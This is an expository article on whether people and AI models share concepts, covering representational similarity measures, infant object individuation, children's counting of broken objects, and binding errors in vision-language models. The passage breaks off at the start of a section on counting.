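# Conceptual alignment: when people and AI systems share a concept, and when their representations only correlate

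## What it means for two systems to share a concept

Conceptual alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and an AI model, use the same concepts. People can easily confuse it with something weaker, a resemblance between the patterns inside the two systems. For example, two simple systems might respond to cards with black dots on them. One responds more strongly when a card has more dots, and the other when the dots cover more total area. If all the dots are the same size, the two sets of responses correlate perfectly, because twice as many dots cover twice the area. Nobody could tell from those cards alone which system tracks number and which tracks area.

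A *representation* is the internal state with which a system encodes an input. In a neural network it is usually a vector, a list of numbers giving the activation of each unit in some layer. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems' representations of the same inputs have a similar structure. A *concept* is what a system uses to sort things into kinds, tell one instance from another, and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a dog can tell dogs from foxes, can say that there are two dogs in the yard and that one of them was there yesterday, and expects a dog to bark. Two systems are conceptually aligned to the extent that they do these things in the same way.

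Researchers use the term "conceptual alignment" in different senses. The survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists "concept(ual) alignment" as one of several names for representational alignment. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same phrase for a more demanding requirement, that AI systems should understand the world in terms of the concepts that people use. The dot systems have representational alignment, at least on those cards, but don't meet this second requirement.

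### Comparing what happens inside

Two systems rarely have parts that correspond. A brain has no unit 412 to set beside unit 412 of a network. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, gets around this by comparing distances. A researcher shows both systems the same inputs. For each system separately, the researcher works out how far apart its representations of every pair of inputs lie, and puts the results in a table. Then the researcher correlates one table with the other:

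$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(d(x_i,x_j),\;d(y_i,y_j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two systems' representations of input $i$, $d$ is a measure of distance and $\rho$ is a correlation. A high score means that inputs close together in one system are also close together in the other. The systems need not be of the same kind, so researchers have used RSA to compare brain scans with recordings from single cells, and people with monkeys and computer models. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that RSA fixes neither the distance measure nor the statistic that compares the tables.

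Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes that freedom. In its common linear form, the researcher subtracts each unit's average activation and then multiplies the representations of every pair of inputs together (a dot product). This gives a table of similarities instead of distances, $K$ for one system and $L$ for the other, and the score is the cosine between the two tables:

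$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The measure runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a system's representations together, or scaling them all up by the same factor, leaves it unchanged.

RSA and CKA each give one number for a whole set of inputs, while a linear probe tests whether a particular piece of information can be read from a network's activations. The probe is a simple classifier (or a straight-line fit, if the target is a quantity) that a researcher trains on those activations. If it does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) note in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity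 Analysis* that several critics have argued that reading a signal out of neural activity does not guarantee that later stages of the brain read it too.

In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal state and checks whether the output changes too. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe 2023 work in which Zou and colleagues looked for dimensions of models' representations associated with honesty, then altered the representations along those dimensions to make honest behaviour more likely. Unlike a probe, an intervention that changes behaviour provides evidence that the state affects what the system does.

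### The dots worked through

Suppose each system sees four cards, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 dots, and its response equals the quantity it tracks. The counting system responds 1, 2, 3, 4. Its distance table has six entries, one for each pair of cards. The distance is 1 for the three pairs that differ by one dot, 2 for the two pairs that differ by two dots, and 3 for the pair that differs by three.

If all dots are the same size, the total black areas are also 1, 2, 3 and 4. The area system then has the same table, and the correlation is 1.0.

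If we redraw the cards so that the areas run 4, 3, 2, 1, the one-dot card has a single huge dot and the four-dot card has four tiny ones. This reverses the area system's responses but doesn't change the distances between them. The gap between 4 and 3, for example, equals the gap between 1 and 2, so the tables still correlate at 1.0.

If we redraw them once more, with areas of 2, 4, 1 and 3, the area system's six distances become 2, 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, while the counting system's are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists is −0.8. A rank correlation, which many users of RSA prefer, gives −0.9.

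Suppose someone also shows the two systems every pair of cards and asks which card has more. Each system picks the card it responds to more strongly.

| Black area on the cards with 1, 2, 3 and 4 dots | RSA | CKA | Pairs on which the systems pick the same card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 of 6 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 of 6 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 3 of 6 |

The two systems stayed the same throughout, and only the cards changed. An RSA score therefore depends on the inputs as well as the systems, and quoting it as a property of the systems alone leaves the inputs out. The middle row is more troubling. With the areas reversed, the systems disagree about every pair but score a perfect 1.0, while on the scrambled cards they agree half the time and score −0.8.

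A probe would have done no better on the original cards. When all dots are the same size, a probe trained to read the number of dots from the area system's response will be right every time. On the reversed cards, the same probe will output a count of four for the card that has one dot. An intervention that raises the area system's value for the left-hand card will make it start choosing that card, which proves that the system uses the value but doesn't show whether the value is a number or an area.

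### The same trouble in trained networks

Four cards give only six distances, so a coincidental match is easy to construct. Such coincidences might be extremely rare with thousands of photographs and a large network.

Dujmović and colleagues tested that hope. They took a standard image classifier and trained one copy on ordinary small photographs in ten categories. For other copies, they inserted a single pixel into every training picture, and its position indicated the category. These networks learned to use only the pixel. They classified pictures perfectly when it was present and performed close to chance when it was absent. In one version, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between the ten categories in the normal network's internal representations. On pictures that contained the pixel, the RSA score between this network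 and the normal one was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. When the positions followed no such pattern, the score was much lower.

So a network that looks for a dot in a corner can score as similar to one that recognizes ships and dogs. The researchers call this a "mimic effect", and they call the score's dependence on the choice of pictures a "modulation effect". They also trained networks to rely on a small patch in images that another group had shown to macaques. Those networks matched the activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (an area important for recognizing objects) as well as normally trained networks did.

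The last of these studies partly answers the obvious objection that nobody plants pixels in real datasets, least of all in positions copied from a monkey's brain. In it, the researchers placed the pixels by a rough hierarchy, with pixels for animate things near the bottom of the picture and those for inanimate things near the top, faces near other faces, and so on. That was enough to match a normally trained network's score against recordings from people. Real categories form similar hierarchies. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and neither looks much like an aeroplane, so a system that used only texture could produce much the same distance table as one that used only shape. The studies don't establish that any particular published score arose this way, as the researchers acknowledge, and they add that finding the actual confound in such complicated images would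 be hard. A later workshop version, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, recommends that experimenters manipulate their images to remove such confounds.

More recently, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) used the same images to compare different small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. In half of the networks, an extra term in the training objective pushed each hidden unit to specialize in a single digit. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. The average RSA score was 0.958 between ordinary networks and 0.961 between ordinary and specialized ones, while CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons. A measure of how the units were organized was 0.958 between ordinary networks but 0.502 between ordinary and specialized ones. The ordinary networks also did slightly better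 on heavily blurred digits, getting 31.8% right compared with 28.2% for the specialized ones.

How much this result bears on concepts is debatable. Two people can multiply by different methods and still share the concept of multiplication, and two networks with different wiring might share a concept of the digit seven, to whatever extent a digit classifier can have one. The result is better evidence for the narrower claim that we can't infer from equal scores how a system gets its answers or how it will behave on inputs outside the test.

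The scores can go wrong in other ways. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that RSA can mislead when some features of an input take up more of a representation than others for reasons unrelated to their importance. In a simulation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), correlations unrelated to the task swamped the relevant ones. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* recounts work from 2023 showing that one can push CKA scores to arbitrary values while barely changing what the network computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple class of networks, that RSA tracks what they compute only when constraints force each function to have a unique table of similarities.

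The scores still have some value, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the best case for them. It accepts that raw RSA and CKA pick up factors irrelevant to the task, but argues that one can correct for them, and that networks which solve a hard task economically will then show a shared core geometry that the task itself demands. If that holds up, the mimic effect should matter most for easy tasks with many possible shortcuts (finding a pixel is a very easy task) and least for hard ones. The monkey data behind the decision-variable simulation also give RSA some support, since its scores there rose and fell with the measure that counts only task-relevant signals. A high score is a reason to look further, but it becomes strong evidence only once someone has varied the inputs and found that it stays high.

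### Why shared words don't settle it

People usually decide whether they mean the same thing by talking, without inspecting each other's brains. An AI model that uses "wolf" and "seven" correctly in conversation might seem to have passed the only test people apply to each other.

Rane and colleagues argue that this is premature, drawing on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A speaker points towards a rabbit and says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the speaker might mean a stage in the life of a rabbit, or an undetached part of a rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a stage of its life and many of its attached parts, so all of these translations, and infinitely many others, fit everything the linguist can gather from the speaker's behaviour. Quine concluded that reference is indeterminate, meaning that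 the evidence does not determine what the word refers to.

This problem is deeper than the one with the dots, because a rabbit never appears without its parts. Number and area usually go together too, but anyone can draw a card that separates them.

Rane and colleagues conclude that taking part in a conversation does not guarantee that a speaker shares the other party's concepts, and that claims of mutual understanding should rest on a shared conceptual structure. In one of their examples, an Aristotelian physicist uses "motion" to explain changes of quality, while a Newtonian uses it to explain the paths of projectiles. They also cite a 2016 classifier whose label "wolf" came to mean snow in the background, and a self-driving Uber that killed a woman crossing the road away from a crosswalk because, they say, it had no concept of crossing anywhere else. Both systems are old and far simpler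 than current models, so they illustrate the problem better than they show its extent today. *Alignment Games*, a 2026 framework for people and AI systems working together, still treats this as a problem, since collaborators can interpret a concept differently and their shared language may hide the difference.

A hidden difference between two systems' concepts matters even when their conversation goes well, because it can show up later in a case the conversation didn't cover. Rane and colleagues give the larger reason that a system can hardly share human values without the concepts people use to express them. Their target is communication with AI systems that is "functionally equivalent to natural language communication among humans". This doesn't require a perfect match, since one person can hear "apple" and think of a sweet red one while another thinks of a tart green one, and they still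 manage to talk about apples. Studies of how well people understand each other would supply the standard, with human-level understanding as the minimum.

Functional equivalence is a behavioural target, but the gavagai argument was meant to show that behaviour does not settle which concept a speaker has. On a charitable reading, equivalence has to hold well beyond ordinary chat, including in odd cases, corrections, follow-up questions, and exchanges where one party notices a misunderstanding and repairs it. Rane and colleagues do emphasize this kind of repair. They also hold machines to a higher standard of proof than people, arguing that two people can assume they have similar bodies and experiences.

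They look to representations for help. A language model may place "man" relative to "king" much as it places "woman" relative to "queen", which would suggest that it has recovered some human-like structure. But they caution that such correspondences do not guarantee that a model uses human-understandable concepts in a human-like way. What happened with the planted pixels seems to justify this caution.

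### What the study of representational alignment offers

The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues makes several of the same points and sets out what the field can do. It divides every study into five parts: the data, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the embeddings (the form into which a researcher puts those measurements for comparison) and the function that turns the embeddings into a score. In the dot example, the data are the cards, the systems are the counter and the area-meter, the measurements and embeddings are both the systems' responses, and the function is the correlation of the distance tables. This breakdown is useful because it shows how many choices lie behind a single score. In the dot example, the whole effect came from the data.

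Studies also differ in purpose. Some measure how similar two systems' representations already are. Others try to map both sets of representations into a common space, as when engineers join an image model to a text model. A third group tries to make the representations more similar, for instance by training a vision model on people's judgements of which pictures look alike. A similarity score can be useful for training even if it is poor evidence of shared concepts.

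The survey doesn't recommend any particular score and gives an example to explain why. Suppose one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. A regression that predicts each system from the other would rate them as identical, while RSA would rate them as very different even though they hold the same information. Which score is right depends on whether the question is about what the systems contain or what most of their activity is for.

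According to the survey, shape and texture go together in natural photographs, which can hide differences in how much people and networks rely on each. The choice of data can also affect what individual units appear to encode. Some neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018, appeared to encode song titles when researchers examined them with one collection of text, and dates of historical events with another. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend combining natural inputs with controlled ones that separate such confounded features, and testing on categories not used in the analysis.

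They also say that aligned representations are neither necessary for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them. Two sorting programs, for example, can work in different ways and return the same sorted list. They make the modest, believable claim that representations and outputs shape each other as a system learns, so a mismatch in representations can help to explain a mismatch in behaviour, and sometimes to fix it.

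### Four tests

The four tests below combine points from these papers, none of which offers a checklist for deciding whether two systems share a concept. Two systems can pass one test and fail the rest, so sharing a concept is better thought of as a matter of degree.

1. *The systems give the same verdicts on new cases that separate the concept from its correlates.* For number and area, the reversed cards are such a case, and so is a set of cards that all have the same amount of black. The single-pixel networks fail as soon as somebody removes the pixel. The difficulty is that somebody has to suspect the pixel first, so a pass is only as good as the tester's list of suspects.

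2. *They use the same units.* If two dots overlap, is that one thing or two? Asking "how many?" also looks like the way to catch out the speaker who said "gavagai", since one rabbit has a great many parts. Quine did not think that it would, because the linguist has to translate "how many" and "the same" as well, and can adjust those translations to fit. That leaves the test as good evidence and short of proof. It still catches differences that sorting alone would miss, because a system that says "rabbit" at all the right moments may be dividing the scene quite differently.

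3. *They draw the same inferences.* Rane and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which a child watches someone pour liquid from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one. Young children say that the tall glass has more in it. They saw what the adult saw and they know the word "more", but they don't infer that pouring leaves the amount unchanged. With the dots, the matching question is what happens when every dot doubles in area. For a system with the concept of number, the answer is nothing.

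4. *Each has an internal state that stands for the concept, and uses it.* Muttenthaler and colleagues count a system's internal responses as representations to the extent that they play that role in its behaviour, and the same standard suits concepts. A probe can find a candidate state and an intervention can show that the output depends on it. The two systems need not have the same wiring. The reason to ask for such a state at all is that the other tests only ever cover a finite number of cases, and knowing how a system reaches its answers is some guide to what it will do on the next one. In practice the test is lopsided, because researchers can rewrite almost any activation in a network and very little in a person.

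## How people and vision models decide what counts as one object

*Object individuation* means deciding where one object ends and the next begins, and whether something seen twice is one thing or two. The answer depends on what kind of thing a person has in mind. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, point out that nobody can say how many there are in a pack of cards without knowing what to count, since the pack contains fifty-two cards, four suits and billions of molecules. Philosophers use the word *sortal* for a concept, like "card" or "suit", that settles such questions.

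People also use an object's kind to judge whether it is still the same object. A plant that is twice as tall as it was in spring may well be the same plant, but a chair that is twice as tall is a different chair. When a crusher flattens a car, the metal follows an unbroken path through space, yet at some point the car is gone and only a lump of metal remains. An AI model that shared people's concept of an object would have to divide the world in the same way. People don't start out dividing it like this, however, and psychologists have learned a good deal about how what people count as one object changes in early childhood.

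### How infants divide a scene

An adult may separate a cup from its saucer partly because she knows what cups look like. Infants lack such knowledge for most kinds of object, so the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, in *Principles of Object Perception* (1990), argued that studying them can reveal a more basic process. She described it with a few principles, of which three matter most here:

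- *Cohesion*: two points on visible surfaces belong to the same object only if a path of connected surface links them.
- *Boundedness*: two points belong to different objects only if no such path links them.
- *Continuity*: a moving object traces exactly one connected path over space and time, so it can't vanish in one place and reappear in another.

Spelke's 1990 list of principles contained cohesion, boundedness, rigidity (objects keep their shape as they move) and no action at a distance. Her later version (Spelke, 1994) includes continuity and merges boundedness into cohesion.

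In this account, motion is a main cue to what counts as one object. *Gestalt relations and object perception*, by Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, describes experiments in which 4-month-olds saw the top and bottom of an object whose middle was hidden. When the two ends moved together, the infants seemed to perceive a single object. Adults use similar colouring, smooth outlines and regular shapes to see where one object ends and the next begins, but infants don't appear to.

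Infants can't report how many objects they perceive, so researchers time how long infants look at a scene. Infants tend to look longer at something new or unexpected. A researcher shows an event several times, often until the infant loses interest, and then reveals one of two outcomes. If infants look longer at one outcome than their usual preferences would predict, the researcher infers that they expected the other.

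One such experiment uses two screens with a gap between them. An object comes out from behind the left screen and goes back, and then an identical object comes out from behind the right screen and goes back. Nothing crosses the gap. Adults conclude that there are two objects, and Xu (1999) reports in *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* that 4-month-olds do too. Xu and Carey repeated the experiment with twelve 10-month-olds. When the screens were removed, the infants looked for an average of 9.3 seconds at one object and 7.5 seconds at two. Before seeing the event, they had looked slightly longer at two. Because the objects were identical, the infants could only have worked out that there were two from the fact that nothing crossed the gap.

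### Two different toys behind one screen

Xu and Carey then removed the gap and used two different toys. A toy duck came out from one side of a single wide screen and went back, and then a white ball came out from the other side and went back. This happened several times, and the infant never saw both toys at once. The experimenter then took the screen away to reveal either both toys or just one. An adult expects two toys, because a duck and a ball are different kinds of object.

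The 10-month-olds showed no sign of expecting two toys. Infants already preferred looking at two toys, so the experiment tested whether the event would weaken that preference. Infants who had seen no event looked at one toy for 8.3 seconds and at two for 11.7. Those who had seen the duck and ball (or a truck and an elephant) appear one at a time looked for 7.3 and 10.3 seconds, almost the same gap. For another group, the experimenter began by bringing out both toys together for about three seconds. This changed the pattern, so 10-month-olds were able to do the task when they could use location to tell the toys apart.

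The last experiment compared infants of two ages, using a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book, which their parents said were familiar to them. The baseline came from trials with other toys, before the infants saw the main event.

| Average looking time in seconds | Baseline, one object | Baseline, two objects | After the event, one object | After the event, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-month-olds | 6.6 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
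| 12-month-olds | 8.1 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

Twelve of the sixteen 12-month-olds had looked longer at two objects in the baseline, but only four did so after the event. The loss of this preference is stronger evidence than the one-second difference that replaced it. Infants of this age gave similar results with a different method. They reached into a box about twice after seeing a duck and then a ball come out and go back in, but only about once after seeing the same toy come out twice.

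One experiment showed that the younger infants noticed the difference between the toys, and infants lost interest at the same rate whether or not they had seen the toys together. A linear probe trained on a 10-month-old's brain activity could perhaps have distinguished "duck" from "ball", and a researcher might have concluded that the infant had both concepts. But the infant would still have lacked part of the adult concepts, which is that a duck and a ball are two objects. Lin (2024) describes the same pattern for other features. Infants notice when a large ball goes behind a narrow screen and a small one comes out, for example, but those who have learned that a feature matters in this way still fail to use it to work out how many objects there are.

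The 10-month-olds differed from adults, but it is less clear how they did represent the toys. Xu and Carey suggest that they may have left open whether there was one object or two, as an adult might after seeing a leaf on the pavement in the morning and a leaf in the same spot at night. Or they may have represented a single object that was sometimes yellow and duck-shaped and sometimes white and round, in which case their liking for two toys could have hidden any surprise at seeing two.

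Twelve months isn't a clean dividing line. Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) note that 12-month-olds use a difference in shape when it separates two kinds of object, but not when it separates two cups. This could be because they think in kinds, or because objects of different kinds usually differ in more ways than two cups do. Language may also play a part. Among the 10-month-olds, the thirteen whose parents thought they understood at most one of the four test words kept their preference for two objects, while the ten who understood two or three words looked equally long at both outcomes. These groups are small, and the word counts are parents' guesses. Xu and Carey draw no conclusion about whether words help infants form kinds or kinds help them learn words.

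For a fraction of a second, adults, like infants, give location more weight than kind when judging whether they are seeing the same object. If two coloured shapes alternate rapidly between positions, adults see the shortest possible movement, even if a red square then seems to keep turning into a green circle.

### Broken forks

Preschool children use the word "fork" correctly, but when they count forks, they often count each piece of a broken one. Shipley and Shepperson (1990) asked children to count objects in drawings where some of the objects were in pieces. One drawing showed four whole forks and a fifth in two pieces, and children who were asked "how many forks are there?" typically counted six. Adults counted differently when asked about "things" instead of "forks". Children counted the pieces separately with either word, 89% of the time with one arrangement of the drawing and 56%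 with another.

*The robustness of pre-school children's tendency to count discrete physical objects* describes an experiment in which some 3- and 4-year-olds watched a "naughty Ted" break a toothbrush in half, yet still tended to count each half separately. Children seem to stop making this error by about the age of six, without anyone teaching them to avoid it.

Shipley and Shepperson thought that young children are disposed to count separate physical objects, perhaps because adults teach counting by giving each separate thing a number. On this view, the child's concept has to change. Wagner and Carey (2003) extended the finding from objects to events by asking 3-, 4- and 5-year-olds and adults to count both under different descriptions. Children tended to count the stages of a single completed action as separate events, much as they counted the pieces of a fork. Wagner and Carey took this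 to mean that children need language to guide them towards wholes, whereas adults pick out wholes automatically.

Brooks, Pogue and Barner (2011), in *Piecing together numerical language*, found that children's tendency to treat pieces of a broken object as whole objects goes beyond counting. When asked whether a character with two whole shoes or one with a single shoe cut into three had more shoes, children chose based on the number of pieces nearly 80% of the time. But they didn't count parts that had their own names, and when describing a fork broken in two, they said "two forks" only about a third of the time. Brooks and colleagues propose that children who don't yet know what counts as one of something treat each separate physical object as one by default.

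Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) argued that the concept might not need to change. In their account, the noun "fork" only partly determines what counts as one fork. Adults exclude a broken-off handle because they know that a speaker who meant the handle would have said "a piece of a fork", and children don't readily think of that alternative. Children became less likely to count pieces of a sock as whole socks when the researchers prompted them to use phrases such as "piece of sock". This result is hard to reconcile with the view that children have a different concept of a sock from adults, because a brief reminder of a phrase shouldn't change a concept.

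*Lexical, syntactic, and pragmatic sources of countability* similarly argues that grammar and word meaning help determine whether a noun refers to countable individuals, but not which individuals those are. Adults are also less strict than they seem, and in the right context they accept a partial object as a fork and count it. The human standard for an AI model to match is therefore a range of answers that varies with the question and the situation.

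The dispute bears directly on how to interpret a model's mistakes. Everybody agrees that the children said "six", but some psychologists think the children's concept differs from an adult's, while others think they have the same concept and less skill with language. The wrong answer alone couldn't show which explanation was right, and psychologists made progress only by running further experiments that changed the wording.

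### The binding problem

A system that represents several objects at once has to keep track of which features belong together. Suppose that a simple network has one unit for each feature, including red, green, square and circle. A picture of a green square and a red circle switches on all four of these units, and so does a picture of a red square and a green circle. If the network represents a scene by adding up the features of everything in it, the two totals are the same:

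$$(\text{green}+\text{square})+(\text{red}+\text{circle})=(\text{red}+\text{square})+(\text{green}+\text{circle})$$

Suppose someone asks whether the first picture contains a red square. The network's answer is yes, because "red" and "square" are both on. Psychologists call this mistake an *illusory conjunction*. The *binding problem* is how a system can keep each object's features together without mixing them with those of other objects. Real networks also encode where things are, so they don't lose the pairing completely as this one does. But when objects have to share the same units, their features can still interfere.

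One way to keep track of which colour goes with which shape is to have a separate unit for every combination, such as "red square" and "green circle". With eight colours and eight shapes, this takes 64 units instead of 16, and each further feature multiplies the total. Nothing the system learns about red triangles carries over to other red objects, either. People mostly attend to one object at a time instead. When they have to answer too quickly for that, or when their attention is overloaded, they report combinations that weren't there, such as a red square.

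Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, proposed that the vision-language models (VLMs) of the time had the same problem. VLMs take images and text and answer in text. The four main ones in the study were GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. They could describe complicated photographs but had trouble with simple pictures of a few coloured shapes.

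The first task came from research on human vision. The models had to say whether a picture contained a certain target among 4 to 50 other shapes. In the easy version, the target was a green circle among red circles, so any green meant the target was present. All four models were right every time, however many red circles there were. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Every picture contained both green shapes and Ls, so only the combination identified the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. Since the easy version contained just as many objects, number alone can't explain the failures.

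In another task, the models had to list the colour and shape of each object in a scene. The researchers counted *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and mixing up their features could produce a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets. Image generators, which draw a scene from a written description, showed the same trend.

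These are good tests, but the scoring was coarse. Campbell and colleagues counted the changes needed to correct a model's list, which combined missed objects and colours attached to the wrong shape in one score. They also varied the number of triplets by using more or fewer colours and shapes. The objects in a picture with many triplets therefore resemble each other more, which could make the picture harder for other reasons.

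In the counting task, models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, which should be greatest between objects with the same features. But swapping colours and shapes among a dozen identical red circles could not produce a wrong object, so the difficulty must lie more in telling the circles apart (individuation) than in matching colours to shapes. A simpler possible cause is that the models were told to describe each object before giving the total, and it is easier to keep your place in a list of twelve different descriptions than in one that repeats "red circle" twelve times.

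A final experiment gives the most direct evidence that crowding caused the errors. The models had to decide which of two pairs of objects matched a third pair in its relations, such as "same shape, different colour". The researchers showed all three pairs in one image or each pair in its own image. With separate images, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% at naming every feature and from 91% to 99% on the matching task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no room to improve. Gemini named all the features correctly in both conditions but improved only from 56% to 60% on the matching task, so its matching errors had another cause.

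### Drawing lines across the picture

If crowding causes the errors, a model might do better when guided through a picture bit by bit. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four resulting rows, and told the model to scan the image row by row.

The counting tests used computer-generated scenes with 10 to 20 target objects. On flat (2D) shapes, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 5.8% to 40.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. Llama 4 rose from 6.3% to 19.1%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 8.5% to 10.7%. The effect was much smaller on real photographs, where GPT-4o rose from 29.8% to 35.7% and Qwen2.5-VL fell slightly.

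Izadi and colleagues conclude that structure in the image helps models bind features to objects. They also found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the question worked less well on every task than adding the lines to the image. They take this to mean that reasoning in words can't repair features the model has already mixed up when encoding the image.

Their control experiments support this reading better for visual search than for counting. On a subset of the 2D scenes, GPT-4o counted correctly 16.9% of the time without lines, 19.1% with lines alone, and 31.6% with lines and row numbers. Most of the gain in counting therefore depended on the numbers, which may have helped GPT-4o keep a running tally by row without changing how well it perceived the shapes. In the search task, the score rose from 0.48 without lines to 0.70 with lines alone and 0.73 with lines and row numbers, so the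 lines themselves seem to account for most of the gain.

With the numbered rows, Qwen's average accuracy rose to 40.8%, but it varied widely with the number of objects. Qwen was right on 45%, 59% and 77% of the scenes with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but on only 13% and 10% of those with 14 and 18. If it were just seeing the objects more clearly, it should not have done best on the most crowded scenes. Because 12, 16 and 20 all divide evenly into four rows, Qwen may have counted or guessed the number in one row and multiplied by four. If so, part of the improvement is due to which object counts the test happened to include.

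The description task tests binding most directly, since a model has to match each color to the right shape, as in "a red cube and a blue sphere". Gains on this task were modest and uneven. GPT-4o's average number of errors fell from 1.94 to 1.62 on flat scenes and barely changed on 3D ones, while Llama 4 got worse on both. The lines clearly helped some models with some tasks, but the large gains in counting are weak evidence that they did so by solving the binding problem.

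The search results also depend heavily on the images used. Without any lines, GPT-4o averaged 0.48 on the flat scenes and 0.91 on the 3D ones, where the typical target was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Both versions require the model to combine a colour with a shape. Izadi and colleagues suggest that flat scenes crowd objects together more. It is also harder to tell an L from a T than a sphere from a cube, so some apparent binding failures may be failures to recognize the letters.

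### Geometry without words

Spelke's principles belong to a larger theory of *core knowledge*, which holds that people are born with dedicated systems for a few basic domains, including objects and geometry. Wang and Varma, in *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025), asked whether a network could learn the geometric part from training on images alone. They used a test that earlier researchers had given to people with and without schooling. Each item has six images, five of which share a property such as parallel lines, symmetry or having a hole, and the task is to find the odd one out. Wang and Varma counted the image whose representation was least similar to the others as the network's choice.

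The best network, DINOv2, got 48.9% right, while guessing would give 16.7%. Children aged 3 to 6 in the United States had scored 37.7%, and American adults 85.1%. The Mundurucu, an indigenous Amazonian people with little or no formal schooling, had scored 65.3%. Three networks trained to match pictures with captions scored between 24.4% and 37.8%.

DINOv2 also tended to do well and badly on the same classes of problem as the children, with a correlation of 0.91, but that figure is based on only seven class averages, one of them from just three items. It is also little evidence of how the network solved any particular problem, just as matching tables of distances were little evidence about the dots. Wang and Varma have better support for their claim that training on ordinary images can produce some sensitivity to geometry without any built-in knowledge of it. DINOv2 learned from 142 million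 images, though, so this doesn't show how children acquire their sensitivity. Nor does the test show whether the network represents objects, since a network can detect that one image has no hole in it without representing anything as a single thing.

### A different concept, or too many objects?

When a model miscounts fourteen shapes, it may be dividing the picture into different units than a person would, or it may be using the same units and losing track of them. The second explanation fits most of these results better. The 2024 models were close to perfect with few objects, made more errors when objects shared features, and usually did better when a scene was split into separate images. People who have to answer at a glance show much the same pattern in crowded scenes, even though they have the concept of an object.

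Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors are a sign of something human-like, because only a system that represents "red" and "square" separately, and can recombine them, can combine them wrongly. This is plausible for errors that really are false combinations. But a model can also miss a target because its view of the image is too coarse, and that kind of error isn't evidence of how it represents colour and shape.

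A capacity limit doesn't explain why GPT-4o, without the lines, counted 20 flat shapes correctly 13% of the time but 14, 16 or 18 only 1% to 3% of the time. More objects should not make the task easier. The model probably answers with a round number when it can't count the shapes, and is sometimes right. If so, its answers on crowded scenes are partly guesses and contain little information about what it treats as one object.

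The results also don't establish that the models share the human concept. In the synthetic pictures of both VLM studies, each item to count was a complete shape with its own name. A system would get the same totals whether it counted patches of uniform colour, connected surfaces, or members of kinds such as letters and circles. As with the dots of equal size, we can't tell from the totals which of these a model counts. The pictures are also still, so they lack the evidence that matters most to infants, which is what moves together and what path it takes.

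Better test pictures would contain only a few things, so that capacity wasn't an issue, and the correct count would depend on what was treated as one object. The studies of children suggest some examples. A fork in two pieces can be counted as one fork or two connected surfaces, and a dog standing behind a lamp post as one animal or two visible patches. Two touching blocks of the same colour would also work. The question should vary too, from "how many forks?" to "how many pieces?", because adults change their answer and young children often don't. If a model counted six forks in a picture of four whole forks and one broken in two, crowding would be unlikely to be the reason. Even then, given the dispute about the children, it would be worth trying a different wording before concluding that the model has a different concept of a fork.

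If researchers can inspect a model's internal states, they can also look there for the units it uses. Many vision models divide an image into small patches and compute a representation for each. A probe can test whether these representations contain information about whether two patches belong to the same object, even when the patches look different, as a dog's head and tail do on either side of the lamp post. Researchers would still need to intervene on the representations to test whether the model uses this information when it counts dogs.

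## Counting past a few items: children, image generators and vision-language models

Someone who has picked out the right objects in a picture still has to work out how many there are. People can see the number at once when there are up to three objects, and sometimes four. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes this ability, *subitizing*, as the rapid grasp of a small number without counting. When there are more objects and people get only a brief look, they estimate. To get the exact number they have to count, which takes time and is a skill children learn slowly.

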